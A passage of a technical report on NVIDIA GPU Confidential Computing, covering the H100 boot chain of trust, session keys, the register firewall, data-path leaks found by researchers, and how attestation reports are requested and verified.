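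The boot arguments have less protection. They point to a description of the write-protected memory and to a list of memory regions for the GSP's software. The driver creates these structures when it starts the GPU, so NVIDIA's signature on GSP-FMC can't cover them, and the message has no separate signature for them. GSP-FMC therefore has to treat every address and size in them as possibly hostile, because a missing check could let the host attack correctly signed firmware.

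### Working out a header by hand

Two standard headers come before the fields. The first belongs to MCTP, a protocol that lets components inside a computer exchange messages. Bits 31 and 30 mark the start and end of a message. A Chain of Trust message fits in one packet, so the driver sets both bits to 1 and leaves the rest at zero, which gives 0xc0000000.

The second header identifies the command. NVIDIA (2026) defines the header's layout in another Nova source file. The driver shifts each value to its position in a 32-bit number and adds the results. Each hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so shifting a value left by eight bits adds two hexadecimal zeros at the end, and shifting it by 24 bits adds six.

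| Part | Value | Bits | Value in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message type: vendor-defined PCI | 0x7e | 0–6 | 0x0000007e |
| Vendor: NVIDIA | 0x10de | 8–23 | 0x0010de00 |
| Command: Chain of Trust | 0x14 | 24–31 | 0x14000000 |
| Sum | | | 0x1410de7e |

Anyone who records traffic between the driver and the FSP can look for this number. A message that reads or changes a configuration setting has command 0x13, giving 0x1310de7e, and a reply from the FSP has command 0x15, giving 0x1510de7e.

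The reply contains an error code and the number of the command it answers. Nova continues only if the command number matches and the error code is zero. But the reply is unsigned and crosses a link that the host controls, so the host could send Nova a false report of success. The customer can't treat the reply as proof that the GPU started safely and needs a signed attestation report for that.

### How the FSP recognises NVIDIA's key

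According to the kernel documentation, the FSP checks the signature against the public key and hash in the driver's message. By itself, this check would not stop an attacker who signed a malicious GSP-FMC with a new private key and sent the matching public key.

The FSP must therefore compare the supplied key with something it already trusts. NVIDIA has not publicly documented what that is, but it is most likely a hash of the key, as in the company's vehicle computers. A hash would explain why the driver sends the whole key, which would be unnecessary if the FSP already held it.

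The hash could be in fuses, in the boot ROM or in the FSP's firmware. The location would matter if someone stole NVIDIA's private signing key, because NVIDIA couldn't change a hash in the boot ROM of a chip it had already sold. It could change a hash in firmware with an update, although it would also have to stop the GPU from accepting the old firmware.

The owner of an H100 could test part of this by signing an unmodified GSP-FMC with a new key, putting the new key and signature in the message and checking whether the FSP returns an error. If the FSP accepted the program, NVIDIA's signature would offer no protection. An error would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show where the trusted value is or whether an attacker could bypass the comparison. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA about both.

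### Configuration settings and switching GPU-CC mode

The FSP also gives access to the GPU's configuration settings through a protocol called Product Reconfiguration Control. The settings include error correction, NVLink configuration, GPU-CC mode and vGPU mode, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Software can change them without updating the firmware.

Each setting has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which takes effect at a later boot. Nova reads the active value of vGPU mode before it loads any firmware. To do so, it sends four bytes after the two headers: 0x0c to read a setting, 0x02 to request the active value, 0x29 to select vGPU mode, and an unused zero. Changing the second byte to 0x01 would request the persistent value. The FSP replies with a 16-bit number, and Nova accepts only 0 (disabled) or 1 (enabled).

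GPU-CC has three modes. "Off" is normal operation and "on" activates the protections. "Devtools" turns the protections off but makes the driver use the same code paths as "on", so that developers can measure performance. If the hypervisor requests "on" while the GPU is running with GPU-CC off, the persistent value changes to "on", but the active value stays "off" until the GPU resets.

According to the kernel documentation, the persistent values are in the InfoROM. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that the GPU-CC setting is in an EEPROM, a rewritable memory chip on the board. These are probably two names for the same storage.

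Switching modes without a reset would be dangerous in both directions. If the host could turn GPU-CC off while a customer's model was in GPU memory, the firewalls would open and expose the weights. If it could turn GPU-CC on without clearing the GPU, code or settings it had planted earlier might remain in place during the protected session.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how the reset avoids both problems:

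1. The host or the baseboard management controller stores the new mode.
2. The host resets the GPU.
3. The GPU's firmware wipes its memory and state, including all session keys.
4. The firmware sets up the firewall for the chosen mode, and only then opens the PCIe connection.
5. The driver starts a session with the GPU and requests an attestation report.

The GPU wipes itself at every reset, whichever mode it is leaving or entering. Until the wipe finishes, the host can't reach the GPU's registers or memory over PCIe. In GPU-CC mode, the driver can load only once per boot. When the virtual machine and driver exit, the GPU locks until the next reset, so the next customer starts with a fresh boot sequence.

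A dishonest hypervisor could still set GPU-CC to "off" or "devtools" before handing the GPU to a customer. The attestation report records the mode, so the customer can check it before sending any weights.

The order of these steps is also evidence about which processor sets up GPU-CC mode, which remains unsettled. The firmware sets up the firewall before it opens PCIe, but the driver sends GSP-FMC over PCIe. On the H100, the firmware that configures the firewall must therefore already be on the board. This suggests that the FSP runs it, since SEC2 starts only after the GSP in the forum's sequence. SEC2 might still complete the set-up later, or run an earlier program that no public source mentions.

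### What the host can see

An observer on the host can see the code and messages sent to the GPU. GSP-FMC and GSP-RM are in the driver package, so the observer can copy the files and compare their hashes with those from another driver version. The Chain of Trust message crosses PCIe before the driver and GPU have agreed on any session keys, so the observer can record it in full. The observer can also check whether the FSP's status register and the error code in its reply indicate a successful boot.

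The register definitions in Skeggs's patch include another sign of boot progress on Hopper, a lock bit for a RISC-V processor. The host can read this bit but can't change it. The stable-branch version of Nova's FSP code (NVIDIA, 2026) keeps the address of the boot arguments so that the driver can wait for the lock to open. The bit shows that a stage has ended, but not which instructions the processor ran.

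The checks take place inside the chip. The FSP's boot ROM finishes before the driver loads, and the observer can't watch the FSP compare NVIDIA's key with its trusted value. The GPU wipes its memory and sets up the firewall while PCIe is closed. Gu and colleagues had full control of the host and modified the driver to record each step, but they also could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2.

An observer can still test the chain by altering the firmware. Changing one byte of GSP-FMC should make the FSP return an error, and changing one byte of GSP-RM should stop the boot at the next stage. If either altered program runs, the chain is broken. If the GPU rejects both, the test shows only that it catches those particular changes, and it could still have a bug that lets it accept a specially crafted file.

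## Checking the session keys, the register firewall and the encrypted channels

Outsiders can check more of GPU-CC after boot, because the driver and the GPU then exchange data through memory that the host can read, and NVIDIA publishes the source code of the kernel drivers that handle much of this exchange. Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, used both to test whether data stays secret and unaltered between a CVM and an H100. The contents of the messages they could follow were encrypted or signed, but many details around those messages were neither, including queue positions and some completion signals.

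### What the researchers could observe

The test server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. GPU-CC on this server could not yet combine several GPUs, so each of the two test CVMs had one GPU. The CVMs used NVIDIA driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15.

The researchers added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel-mode driver and its open-source driver for unified virtual memory (UVM), which automatically moves data between CPU and GPU memory. CUDA's user-mode driver is closed-source, but it uses the open-source OpenSSL library for encryption, so they loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL that recorded each call. They also dumped shared memory from the hypervisor to see what an attacker would find there, and compared their results with NVIDIA's patents.

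None of this shows what happens inside the GPU. For example, the researchers could record the signature on a command for SEC2 but couldn't watch SEC2 check it.

The results also come from older software. The H100s had VBIOS version 96.00.61, while NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list 96.00.D9 as the minimum for single-GPU GPU-CC on an H100 with driver 580. Someone evaluating a current system should repeat the measurements on it.

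### Deriving 44 keys from one secret

The driver in the CVM opens an SPDM session with the GSP, and their key exchange gives both sides the same master secret. Each side then derives matching session keys from it, so neither has to send them. Key derivation normally puts the secret and a label through a one-way function, which prevents an attacker who steals one session key from using it to work out the others. An attacker who steals the master secret can still derive them all.

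Gu and colleagues list the keys on an H100:

| Processor | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 2 | Driver commands to the resource manager, and its replies |
| GSP | 2 | Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP, one key per direction |
| GSP | 2 | Reports of two kinds of memory fault |
| SEC2 | 4 | Data and command signatures, with separate keys for user mode and kernel mode |
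| SEC2 | 2 | Commands that erase freed memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Data moving into and out of the CPR |

The H100 has eight logical copy engines, which schedule work for the copying hardware. Each engine has four keys, one for each combination of two directions and two privilege levels, which makes 32. The GSP and SEC2 have six keys each, bringing the total to 44, the same number Gu and colleagues give in their conference slides.

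The privilege levels keep the kernel drivers' keys away from ordinary programs but don't separate those programs from one another, because all user-mode channels on the same copy engine share keys. The keys are meant to keep the host out, so a customer who runs untrusted programs inside the CVM needs another way to isolate them.

It is unclear which GSP program handles the master secret. In one place the study puts the SPDM session before GSP-RM starts, and in another it puts the negotiation after GSP-RM's launch. If the session comes first, a smaller program could hold the master secret and give GSP-RM only the keys it needs. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA which program can read the master secret.

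### How counters stop replay

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU encrypts its traffic with AES-GCM and 256-bit keys. AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag for each message, which the receiver recomputes with its own copy of the key. If anyone has altered the message, the tags differ and the receiver rejects it.

AES-GCM combines the key with a number called an initialisation vector (IV), which changes with every message so that a copy of an old message fails the tag check. Each channel (a queue for submitting work) on a copy engine keeps one IV counter per direction. The sender and receiver both advance their counters after every message, and the receiver relies on its own count.

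If the host records message 5 and resends it when the GPU expects message 8, the GPU checks the copy with the IV for message 8. The tag it computes doesn't match the one sent with the copy, so it rejects the message.

An IV must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM encrypts a plaintext *P* by combining it with a keystream *K*, bit by bit, using exclusive or (⊕). The key and IV together determine *K*. If two messages use the same key and IV, their ciphertexts *C₁* and *C₂* give:

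*C₁* ⊕ *C₂* = (*P₁* ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P₂* ⊕ *K*) = *P₁* ⊕ *P₂*

The host can see both ciphertexts, so if it can guess one plaintext, it can work out the other.

Channels on the same copy engine share keys but count messages separately. If two of them started from the same IV, they would use the same IVs with the same key. NVIDIA's release notes describe a 96-bit "deterministic" IV and warn that running out of IVs crashes applications in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. A plain 96-bit counter would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second, so probably only some of the bits count messages. The rest may identify the channel, which would prevent repeats. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA to confirm this, since the code for CUDA's channels is closed.

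Changing the keys regularly limits how much ciphertext an attacker can collect under any one of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. But according to the release notes from the same month, driver 580 did not support key rotation on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In the eight-GPU mode, the customer has to shut down the CVM and relaunch it to get new keys.

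### The protected memory and the register firewall

Encrypting the PCIe traffic would achieve little if the host could read the GPU's memory directly. A host normally accesses a PCIe device through its base address registers (BARs), each of which maps part of the device into the host's address space. On the H100, BAR0 exposes the control registers and BAR2 exposes GPU memory. With GPU-CC off, the host's administrator can use both.

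When GPU-CC is on, the firewall blocks access to the CPR through BAR2. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, gives 90% of GPU memory as an example of the CPR's size, which would be 72 GB on an 80 GB H100. The rest of the memory is for already encrypted data, such as command buffers.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a second firewall that keeps other GPUs from reaching the CPR over NVLink. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

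Hardware called the BAR0 Decoupler hides most of the control registers. To measure its effect, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that reads the whole BAR0 window four bytes at a time. The window is 16 MB, so the scan takes 4,194,304 (0x400000) reads.

| Result of the read | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

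The number of fields that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042.

When the host reads a zero, the firewall may be hiding a register, there may be no register at that address, or the register may contain zero. The true number of readable registers could therefore be higher than 1,042. This ambiguity makes the chip harder for an attacker to map, but also makes the firewall harder to check.

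The scan didn't test writes either. A register can return zero when the host reads it and still accept a new value, and changing a setting could do more damage than reading one.

The host needs some of the registers that remain open. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, for example, the host turned on GPU-CC through BAR0. NVIDIA doesn't publish a list of the open registers or what they do. A temperature reading would probably be harmless, but a register that changed with every computation could let the host follow the customer's work. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what the open registers do and why the host needs them. Meanwhile, the owner of an H100 could read the 1,042 fields repeatedly during a workload to see which ones change.

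### Six routes between the CVM and the GPU

Data passes between the CVM and the GPU through staging buffers that the host can read and alter. Gu and colleagues found six kinds of data path. None of their findings exposes a model's weights or prompts directly.

| Data path | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Queue details in plaintext | Confirmed leak |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Large transfers take longer | Timing signal |
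| Memory fault reports | A visible pointer moves at each fault | Confirmed leak, low risk |
| UVM operations | SEC2's queue and completion signals unprotected | Confirmed leak |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands readable, completion signals unprotected | Confirmed leak |
| CUDA operations | Closed code hides most of the path | Unknown |

### Queue details that the host can read

The driver controls the GPU by sending remote procedure calls (RPCs) to the resource manager on the GSP. The researchers extracted the codes for 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's development kit and used them to decode the driver's calls. The driver encrypts the body of each command but leaves its header in plaintext. The header includes a sequence number and the number of queue elements the command occupies. If a command occupies more than one element, the host can infer its type with high accuracy.

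The host can find these queues easily. The driver keeps a table of 129 addresses in shared memory: one for the table itself, 64 for the command queue and 64 for the reply queue. The table starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page and its first entry is its own address, so the host only has to look for a page that begins with that page's address. In the researchers' memory dump, the page at 0x16921e000 began with the number 0x16921e000. A CVM with 64 GB of memory has about 16.8 million pages, which a computer can check quickly.

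The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could do this to skip, repeat or reorder commands, though they don't report doing so. If the GSP counts messages as the copy engines do, it would reject a repeated command and the attack would only interrupt service. Otherwise, the host could make the GPU carry out a genuine command twice. The driver source should show whether the authentication tag covers the sequence number.

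UVM has a similar weakness in a more complicated design. With GPU-CC off, its driver writes commands into a block of memory called a pushbuffer, adds the block's address to a queue and moves a pointer to show that there is new work. When the GPU finishes, it increments a semaphore, a counter that the driver watches. With GPU-CC on, the driver first has to build protected channels:

1. The driver sends signed commands to SEC2 through a queue in shared memory.
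2. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 pairs of channels, with their queues inside the CPR. In each pair, one channel launches work and the other tracks it.
3. For each job, the driver encrypts the commands and puts them in shared memory.
4. A launch channel decrypts the commands into the CPR and starts them on a copy engine.
5. The GPU encrypts its completion signals before sending them to the driver.

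The queue in step 1 is the weak point because SEC2's queue entries, pointer and semaphore are neither encrypted nor signed. The host could therefore direct SEC2 to a different pushbuffer. SEC2 should reject any commands the host wrote itself, because the host doesn't have the key to sign them. But to reject an older pushbuffer with a valid signature, SEC2 would need a counter in the signed data, and Gu and colleagues describe such counters only for the copy engines.

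In the 2025 preprint, Gu and colleagues classed tampering with this queue as denial of service, which is outside GPU-CC's threat model. In the 2026 version, they describe the same attack but rate it as a leak and a possible partial loss of integrity. The newer rating is safer to use until someone shows that SEC2 rejects old commands.

Memory scrubbing also depends on SEC2. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver divides it into chunks and sends signed commands for SEC2 to overwrite each chunk with zeros. The host can read these commands, so it can tell when the CVM frees memory. Changing them would break the signature, but the host can forge the semaphore that reports completion.

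A forged signal could make the driver reuse memory before SEC2 has erased it. The next program to use that memory, which would be in the same CVM, might then find old data there. The firewall would still keep the host out of the CPR, so the risk is greatest for a customer who runs several users' jobs in one CVM.

### What timing and faults reveal

The driver also moves small blocks of data to and from GPU memory through the GSP. To write a block, the driver encrypts the data, places it in a staging buffer and sends the GSP an RPC. The GSP copies the block and decrypts it into the CPR. For a read, the GSP encrypts the data and the driver decrypts it.

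Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times because the RPC itself accounted for most of the delay. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the RPC queue could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but the researchers did not recover any of the data this way.

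Memory faults, such as a program's attempt to use an invalid address, reveal less to the host. The GSP encrypts a report of each fault and copies it to shared memory for the driver. A pointer that the host can read through BAR0 then moves forward, so the host can count faults but can't read the reports.

The researchers consider this low risk because faults are rare, though they may be more common in programs that rely on UVM, which handles page faults as it moves data between the CPU and GPU. A customer worried about this signal could load all data onto the GPU before starting work.

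### What closed CUDA code leaves unknown

For a company protecting a model, the CUDA path matters most because it carries the weights. It also carries the compiled GPU programs (kernels), their arguments and launch settings, and the queues that start them. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's user-mode driver collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but they couldn't trace how it protected each kind of data.

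They expect that CUDA encrypts weights and kernels for the copy engines, and that a security engine such as SEC2 fetches and decrypts the arguments and launch settings, but they call this speculation. A secure design would need to work this way, but that isn't evidence that NVIDIA's software does.

The evidence for bulk data is better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a test that copied 8.25 GiB from a B200, a Blackwell GPU, to the CPU. OpenSSL's decryption function ran 17,505 times and processed 8.44 GiB, enough to account for the entire transfer. The test did not examine arguments or launch settings.

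The two studies also differ on how a kernel launch reaches the GPU. The benchmark found that GPU-CC adds about 12 microseconds to each launch and attributes the delay to the encrypted command channel to the GSP. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA's user-mode driver handles launches itself and say that only the kernel-mode driver communicates with the GSP. The studies used different GPUs and driver versions, so NVIDIA may have changed the design.

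If launches go through the GSP's command queue, the host could use the plaintext pointers to count them. The benchmark's simulated language model made about 181 launches for each step of text generation, so the host might be able to tell how fast a model generates text. Software can reduce the number of launches by combining them into a CUDA graph, which the GPU runs as a single job.

The owner of an H100 could test for plaintext arguments by launching a kernel many times with a distinctive number as its argument, then searching shared memory for that number from the hypervisor. Finding it would prove a leak, but a failed search would be weaker evidence that there is none, because the number might have been there only briefly or in another form.

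### Proposed fixes and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the details of the RPC queues and SEC2's queue as well as the messages themselves. They suggest hiding the size of memory transfers by making every RPC take the same time or by adding random delays.

SEC2's completion signals are harder to fix, because SEC2 can't encrypt what it sends to the CPU. But a signature would stop the host from forging a signal. SEC2 already computes signatures when it checks the driver's commands, so NVIDIA might be able to add signed signals in firmware. Hiding the signals would still require encryption.

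The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither version of the study mentions a reply. NVIDIA has made one related change, giving memory scrubbing its own keys instead of reusing a kernel-mode key. The 2025 preprint already describes this change, so the 2026 paper did not prompt it. One of the new keys is for encryption, but the drivers examined in the study did not use it. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the scrubbing commands with it.

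### Wiping memory at reset

Scrubbing clears memory during a session, and the wipe at reset keeps the GPU's next user from reading the customer's data. The GPU's firmware finishes that wipe before it opens PCIe, so the host can't stop it by forging a signal to the driver.

In the sequence Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe, the GPU's memory is wiped only at the next boot, so a customer's data may stay in the locked GPU after the CVM exits, until the host resets the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the session keys disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets. A cautious customer can overwrite the weights before shutting down the CVM.

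Gu and colleagues base their account of the wipe on patents and don't report testing it. The owner of an H100 could fill GPU memory with a known pattern in GPU-CC mode, reset the GPU with GPU-CC off, and search the memory through BAR2 before loading a driver. If any of the pattern remained, the wipe would have failed.

### What Blackwell's link encryption changes

Blackwell has hardware to encrypt NVLink and PCIe, but NVIDIA has made more progress with NVLink. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported that systems with eight B200s worked with driver 590. In the benchmark, which used four B200s, encryption reduced the copy engines' NVLink bandwidth by about 11% and increased the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

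PCIe encryption would do more to fix the leaks described above. It relies on the Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) standard, which encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which controls how a device joins a CVM's protected environment. Once the CVM accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory without staging buffers.

The driver could then keep its queues, pointers and semaphores in private memory, and IDE would encrypt them whenever they crossed PCIe. This would close most of the confirmed leaks at once. With staging buffers, NVIDIA's developers have to decide separately how to protect each structure, and Gu and colleagues point out that this makes it easier to miss one. Someone watching the PCIe link could still measure when data moves and roughly how much.

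Blackwell customers can't assume that they have this protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for compatible systems but also describe it as a future feature. Gu and colleagues found that driver 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, although Linux 6.19 added initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. In the June 2026 benchmark, the B200 used staging buffers with driver 595.71.05. A customer should ask whether the CPU, GPU, driver and any PCIe switch between them support TDISP and IDE, and whether the provider has turned both on.

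Direct access also increases the damage a compromised GPU could do. With staging buffers, the GPU can reach only the memory that the CVM shares with it. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose the CVM's private memory too under TDISP, including data the customer never sent to the GPU.

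## Requesting and verifying an attestation report

Encrypted channels keep a company's weights secret only if the GPU at the other end is genuine and runs the firmware NVIDIA intended. The GPU's signed attestation report is the company's evidence for both. The verifier that checks the report can run inside the CVM or on a remote server.

### The procedure in order

By the time attestation starts, the driver and the GPU have already agreed on session keys. The steps below combine the account that Gu and colleagues give for the H100 with NVIDIA's documentation:

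1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random 32-byte number that it uses for one request only.
2. It fetches the GPU's certificates through the driver and checks the signature on each.
3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. It sends the nonce to the GPU, which returns a signed report containing the nonce and a set of measurements.
5. It checks the report's signature and nonce.
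6. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, then fetches NVIDIA's reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each. A RIM is a signed list of the measurements NVIDIA expects for that version.
7. It compares the GPU's measurements with the two lists.
8. If everything matches, software in the CVM marks the GPU as ready.

The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old report. Suppose the host saved a report last month, when the GPU had approved firmware, and has since installed different firmware. The saved report still has a valid signature, but it contains last month's nonce. There are 2^256 possible nonces, so the verifier will not pick the same one again by chance.

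In GPU-CC mode, the GPU won't run CUDA programs until it is marked ready. By default, NVIDIA's local verifier marks it ready only after the attestation check succeeds. The CVM controls this ready setting, so the setting can prevent a job from starting too early by mistake but can't stop a compromised CVM from skipping attestation.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives a different order, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. On the H100, the keys already exist when the verifier requests the report, so the ready switch probably waits for the result instead.

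### Five certificates and two keys

A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to its owner. The verifier needs a chain of them to connect the key that signed the report to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues found five on the H100:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | This GPU's device identity key |
| Device identity | The GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key |
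| Provisioner | The driver | NVIDIA's model key |
| Model | The driver | NVIDIA's root key |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier replaces it | NVIDIA's root key |

Each GPU has its own device identity key in its fuses and signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. On the H100, the GSP probably signs them, although public accounts conflict.

According to the slides by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the device certificate is stored in rewritable memory on the GPU board. An attacker who altered it would gain little, because the change would invalidate NVIDIA's signature.

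The GPU creates the attestation key by a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). In simplified form, it combines a secret *s* from its fuses with a measurement *h* of its firmware, using a one-way function *F*:

*seed* = *F*(*s*, *h*)

The GPU then generates the attestation key pair from the seed. The same chip with the same firmware gets the same seed at every boot, so the GPU doesn't need to store the private key. Changing one byte of the measured firmware changes *h* and produces a different key pair. According to *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's reference page for attestation results, the certificate also includes a firmware identifier that has to match the one in the report.

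The GPU derives a new attestation key after a firmware update, which limits the damage from a leaked key. Suppose version 1 of the firmware has a bug that exposes the key. After an update to version 2, the attacker can't work out the new key from the old one. The attacker can still sign reports with the old key, but that key's certificate identifies version 1, so a verifier that refuses version 1 will reject them.

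A leaked device identity key would be much worse, because the attacker could use it to certify any attestation key with any firmware identifier, and no update could replace the key in the fuses.

Gu and colleagues write that "specific firmware measurements" go into the calculation of the attestation key, but they don't list them. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA for the list, because a change to firmware that isn't on it would not change the key.

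### Why the verifier supplies its own root certificate

A root certificate is signed with its own key, so anyone can make one. An attacker who controlled the driver could create a root certificate in NVIDIA's name and use it to sign a complete set of false certificates, and every signature in that set would be mathematically valid.

The verifier therefore discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. The attacker's model certificate then fails the check because NVIDIA's real root key did not sign it.

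NVIDIA's Python tools keep this copy in a file called verifier_device_root.pem. If the verifier runs in the CVM, an attacker who replaced the file could make the false chain pass. The CPU's attestation therefore has to cover the file, along with the rest of the CVM's software.

### Asking whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate

A certificate with a valid signature may belong to a GPU that NVIDIA no longer considers trustworthy, for example because its key has leaked. NVIDIA runs an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service that reports each certificate's current status as good, revoked or unknown.

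The CVM's network traffic passes through the host, which could save a "good" OCSP response and replay it after NVIDIA revokes the certificate. To prevent this, the verifier can include a nonce in its OCSP request. NVIDIA's attestation results show separately whether the response's nonce matched and whether its signature was valid.

The sample query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits the nonce and disables OpenSSL's verification of the response. The command is adequate for looking up a certificate by hand but not for an automated check.

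NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result. The customer should decide in advance whether to send weights to a GPU with that warning. The safer choice is to wait until NVIDIA lifts the hold.

### What the 64 records measure

An attestation report has 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash of one or more parts of the GPU's state. A separate block of signed plaintext gives details such as the driver and VBIOS versions. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud group the measurements as follows:

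| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fuses | Debug settings, revoked firmware, GPU-CC features |
| VBIOS | Signatures of firmware in flash memory, device initialisation tables |
| Driver-loaded microcode | Signatures of firmware for the security processors |
| Initialisation state | PCIe firewall settings, state of the debug interfaces |
| Runtime state | Production or development policy, security modes of the GPU's engines |

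Some of these values stay fixed for the whole session, while others can change after boot. A customer can request a new report at any time to check them again.

The GPU keeps its measurements in dedicated hardware registers that firmware can extend, according to the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. In the usual form of this operation, the hardware joins a new measurement *m* to the current value *r* and stores the hash of the two:

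*r_new* = *H*(*r* ∥ *m*)

If the GPU measures item A and then item B, the register holds *H*(*H*(*r* ∥ *A*) ∥ *B*). Firmware that runs later can add another measurement but can't remove A or restore the earlier value. The final hash also depends on the order of the measurements.

NVIDIA's engineers chose to measure only selected registers that matter for security, because it would have been impractical to measure every register and all of the GPU's memory, or to calculate the expected values. A setting that isn't measured could therefore change without affecting the report.

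Customers also can't tell which record covers which setting, because NVIDIA's GPU RIM files give the entries generic names such as Measurement_1. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* does have a table explaining what each record measures, but for ConnectX-8 network cards. A similar table for GPUs would show a customer whether a mismatch involved the PCIe firewall or something less important.

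### Comparing the report with the RIM files

NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS images separately, so each has its own RIM. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes a RIM as a file that contains the GPU model, the firmware or driver version and the expected SHA-384 hashes, and ends with NVIDIA's signature. The verifier checks that signature through another certificate chain, again using a local copy of the root certificate.

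The driver RIM and the VBIOS RIM cover different records. Let *D* and *V* be the sets of record numbers in each file, *m_i* the GPU's measurement for record *i*, and *A_i* the values that NVIDIA allows for it. The comparison succeeds if both of these conditions hold:

- *D* ∩ *V* is empty, so the files never give competing values for the same record.
- *m_i* ∈ *A_i* for every *i* in *D* ∪ *V*.

Some measurements, such as user-chosen policies and logs of security events, have no single correct value that NVIDIA could publish. If these matter to the customer, the CVM has to examine them itself.

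### A report that passes and one that fails

Suppose the company's H100 has driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01, the example versions in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The verifier fetches the RIM for each and produces the results below. The last column draws on the general part of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* and on its more detailed Python edition.

| Check | Passing result | What a failure suggests |
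|---|---|---|
| Nonce in the report | Matches | A replayed report or a software fault |
| GPU certificates | Valid, status good | A false, expired or revoked certificate, or a missing root file |
| Firmware identifier | Matches the certificate | The report and the certificate describe different firmware |
| Report signature | Verified | Corruption, tampering or a bug in the GPU's software |
| RIM files | Found | An unsupported version or a network problem |
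| RIM signatures | Verified | An altered file or the wrong driver or VBIOS version |
| Measurements | Success | Devtools mode, an unsupported version, or altered hardware or software |
| Secure boot | Enabled | A GPU that may accept unapproved firmware |
| Debug facilities | Disabled | A GPU that may expose its internal state |

The company's key server can now release the key to the encrypted weights. It should check NVIDIA's overall verdict and also apply its own rules to the individual results. For example, it could reject a GPU that has debugging enabled or a certificate on hold.

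Now suppose the hypervisor starts the same GPU in devtools mode, which turns off GPU-CC's protections. The GPU is still genuine, so the certificate, nonce and signature checks all pass. But one runtime measurement depends on whether the GPU is in production or development mode, so the comparison fails. The verifier lists the records that don't match, and the key server withholds the key.

NVIDIA advises the customer to confirm that the GPU is in production mode, reset it, reload the driver and try again. If supported versions still fail, the customer should stop using the system. It's worth saving the failed report before the reset, because a successful second attempt wouldn't explain why the first one failed.

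If record 9 fails after every reboot of the CVM but matches after a full stop and restart, the cause is more likely leftover state than altered firmware, because altered firmware would probably cause a mismatch both times. In either case, the company should withhold its weights until a report passes.

### Local verification and NVIDIA's remote service

A local verifier runs inside the CVM and compares the measurements there. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its version, so a customer can read how it reaches a result. But NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that this method still depends on two of the company's cloud services, one that supplies the RIM files and one that answers OCSP requests.

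The Python tool can also read RIM files from disk, so a customer could download them in advance. Revocation is harder to check offline because a certificate's status can change at any time. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises system for isolated networks that stores RIM and OCSP data under an agreement with NVIDIA. Customers who use Trust Outpost need to decide how old a stored OCSP response can be before they reject it.

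With the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), NVIDIA's servers compare the measurements and return a signed token with the results. This suits a customer outside the CVM, who can check NVIDIA's signature on the token without relying on a verdict from inside the CVM. But the customer can't inspect the running service. NRAS has error codes for failing to reach an enclave and for failing to fetch a "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests that NVIDIA runs part of the service in Amazon's Nitro isolation technology.

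A customer who verifies the report locally has more control over the comparison but still relies on NVIDIA for the certificates, their revocation status and the expected measurements. NVIDIA discourages running the local verifier on its own in production and recommends using it through the company's attestation software development kit (SDK).

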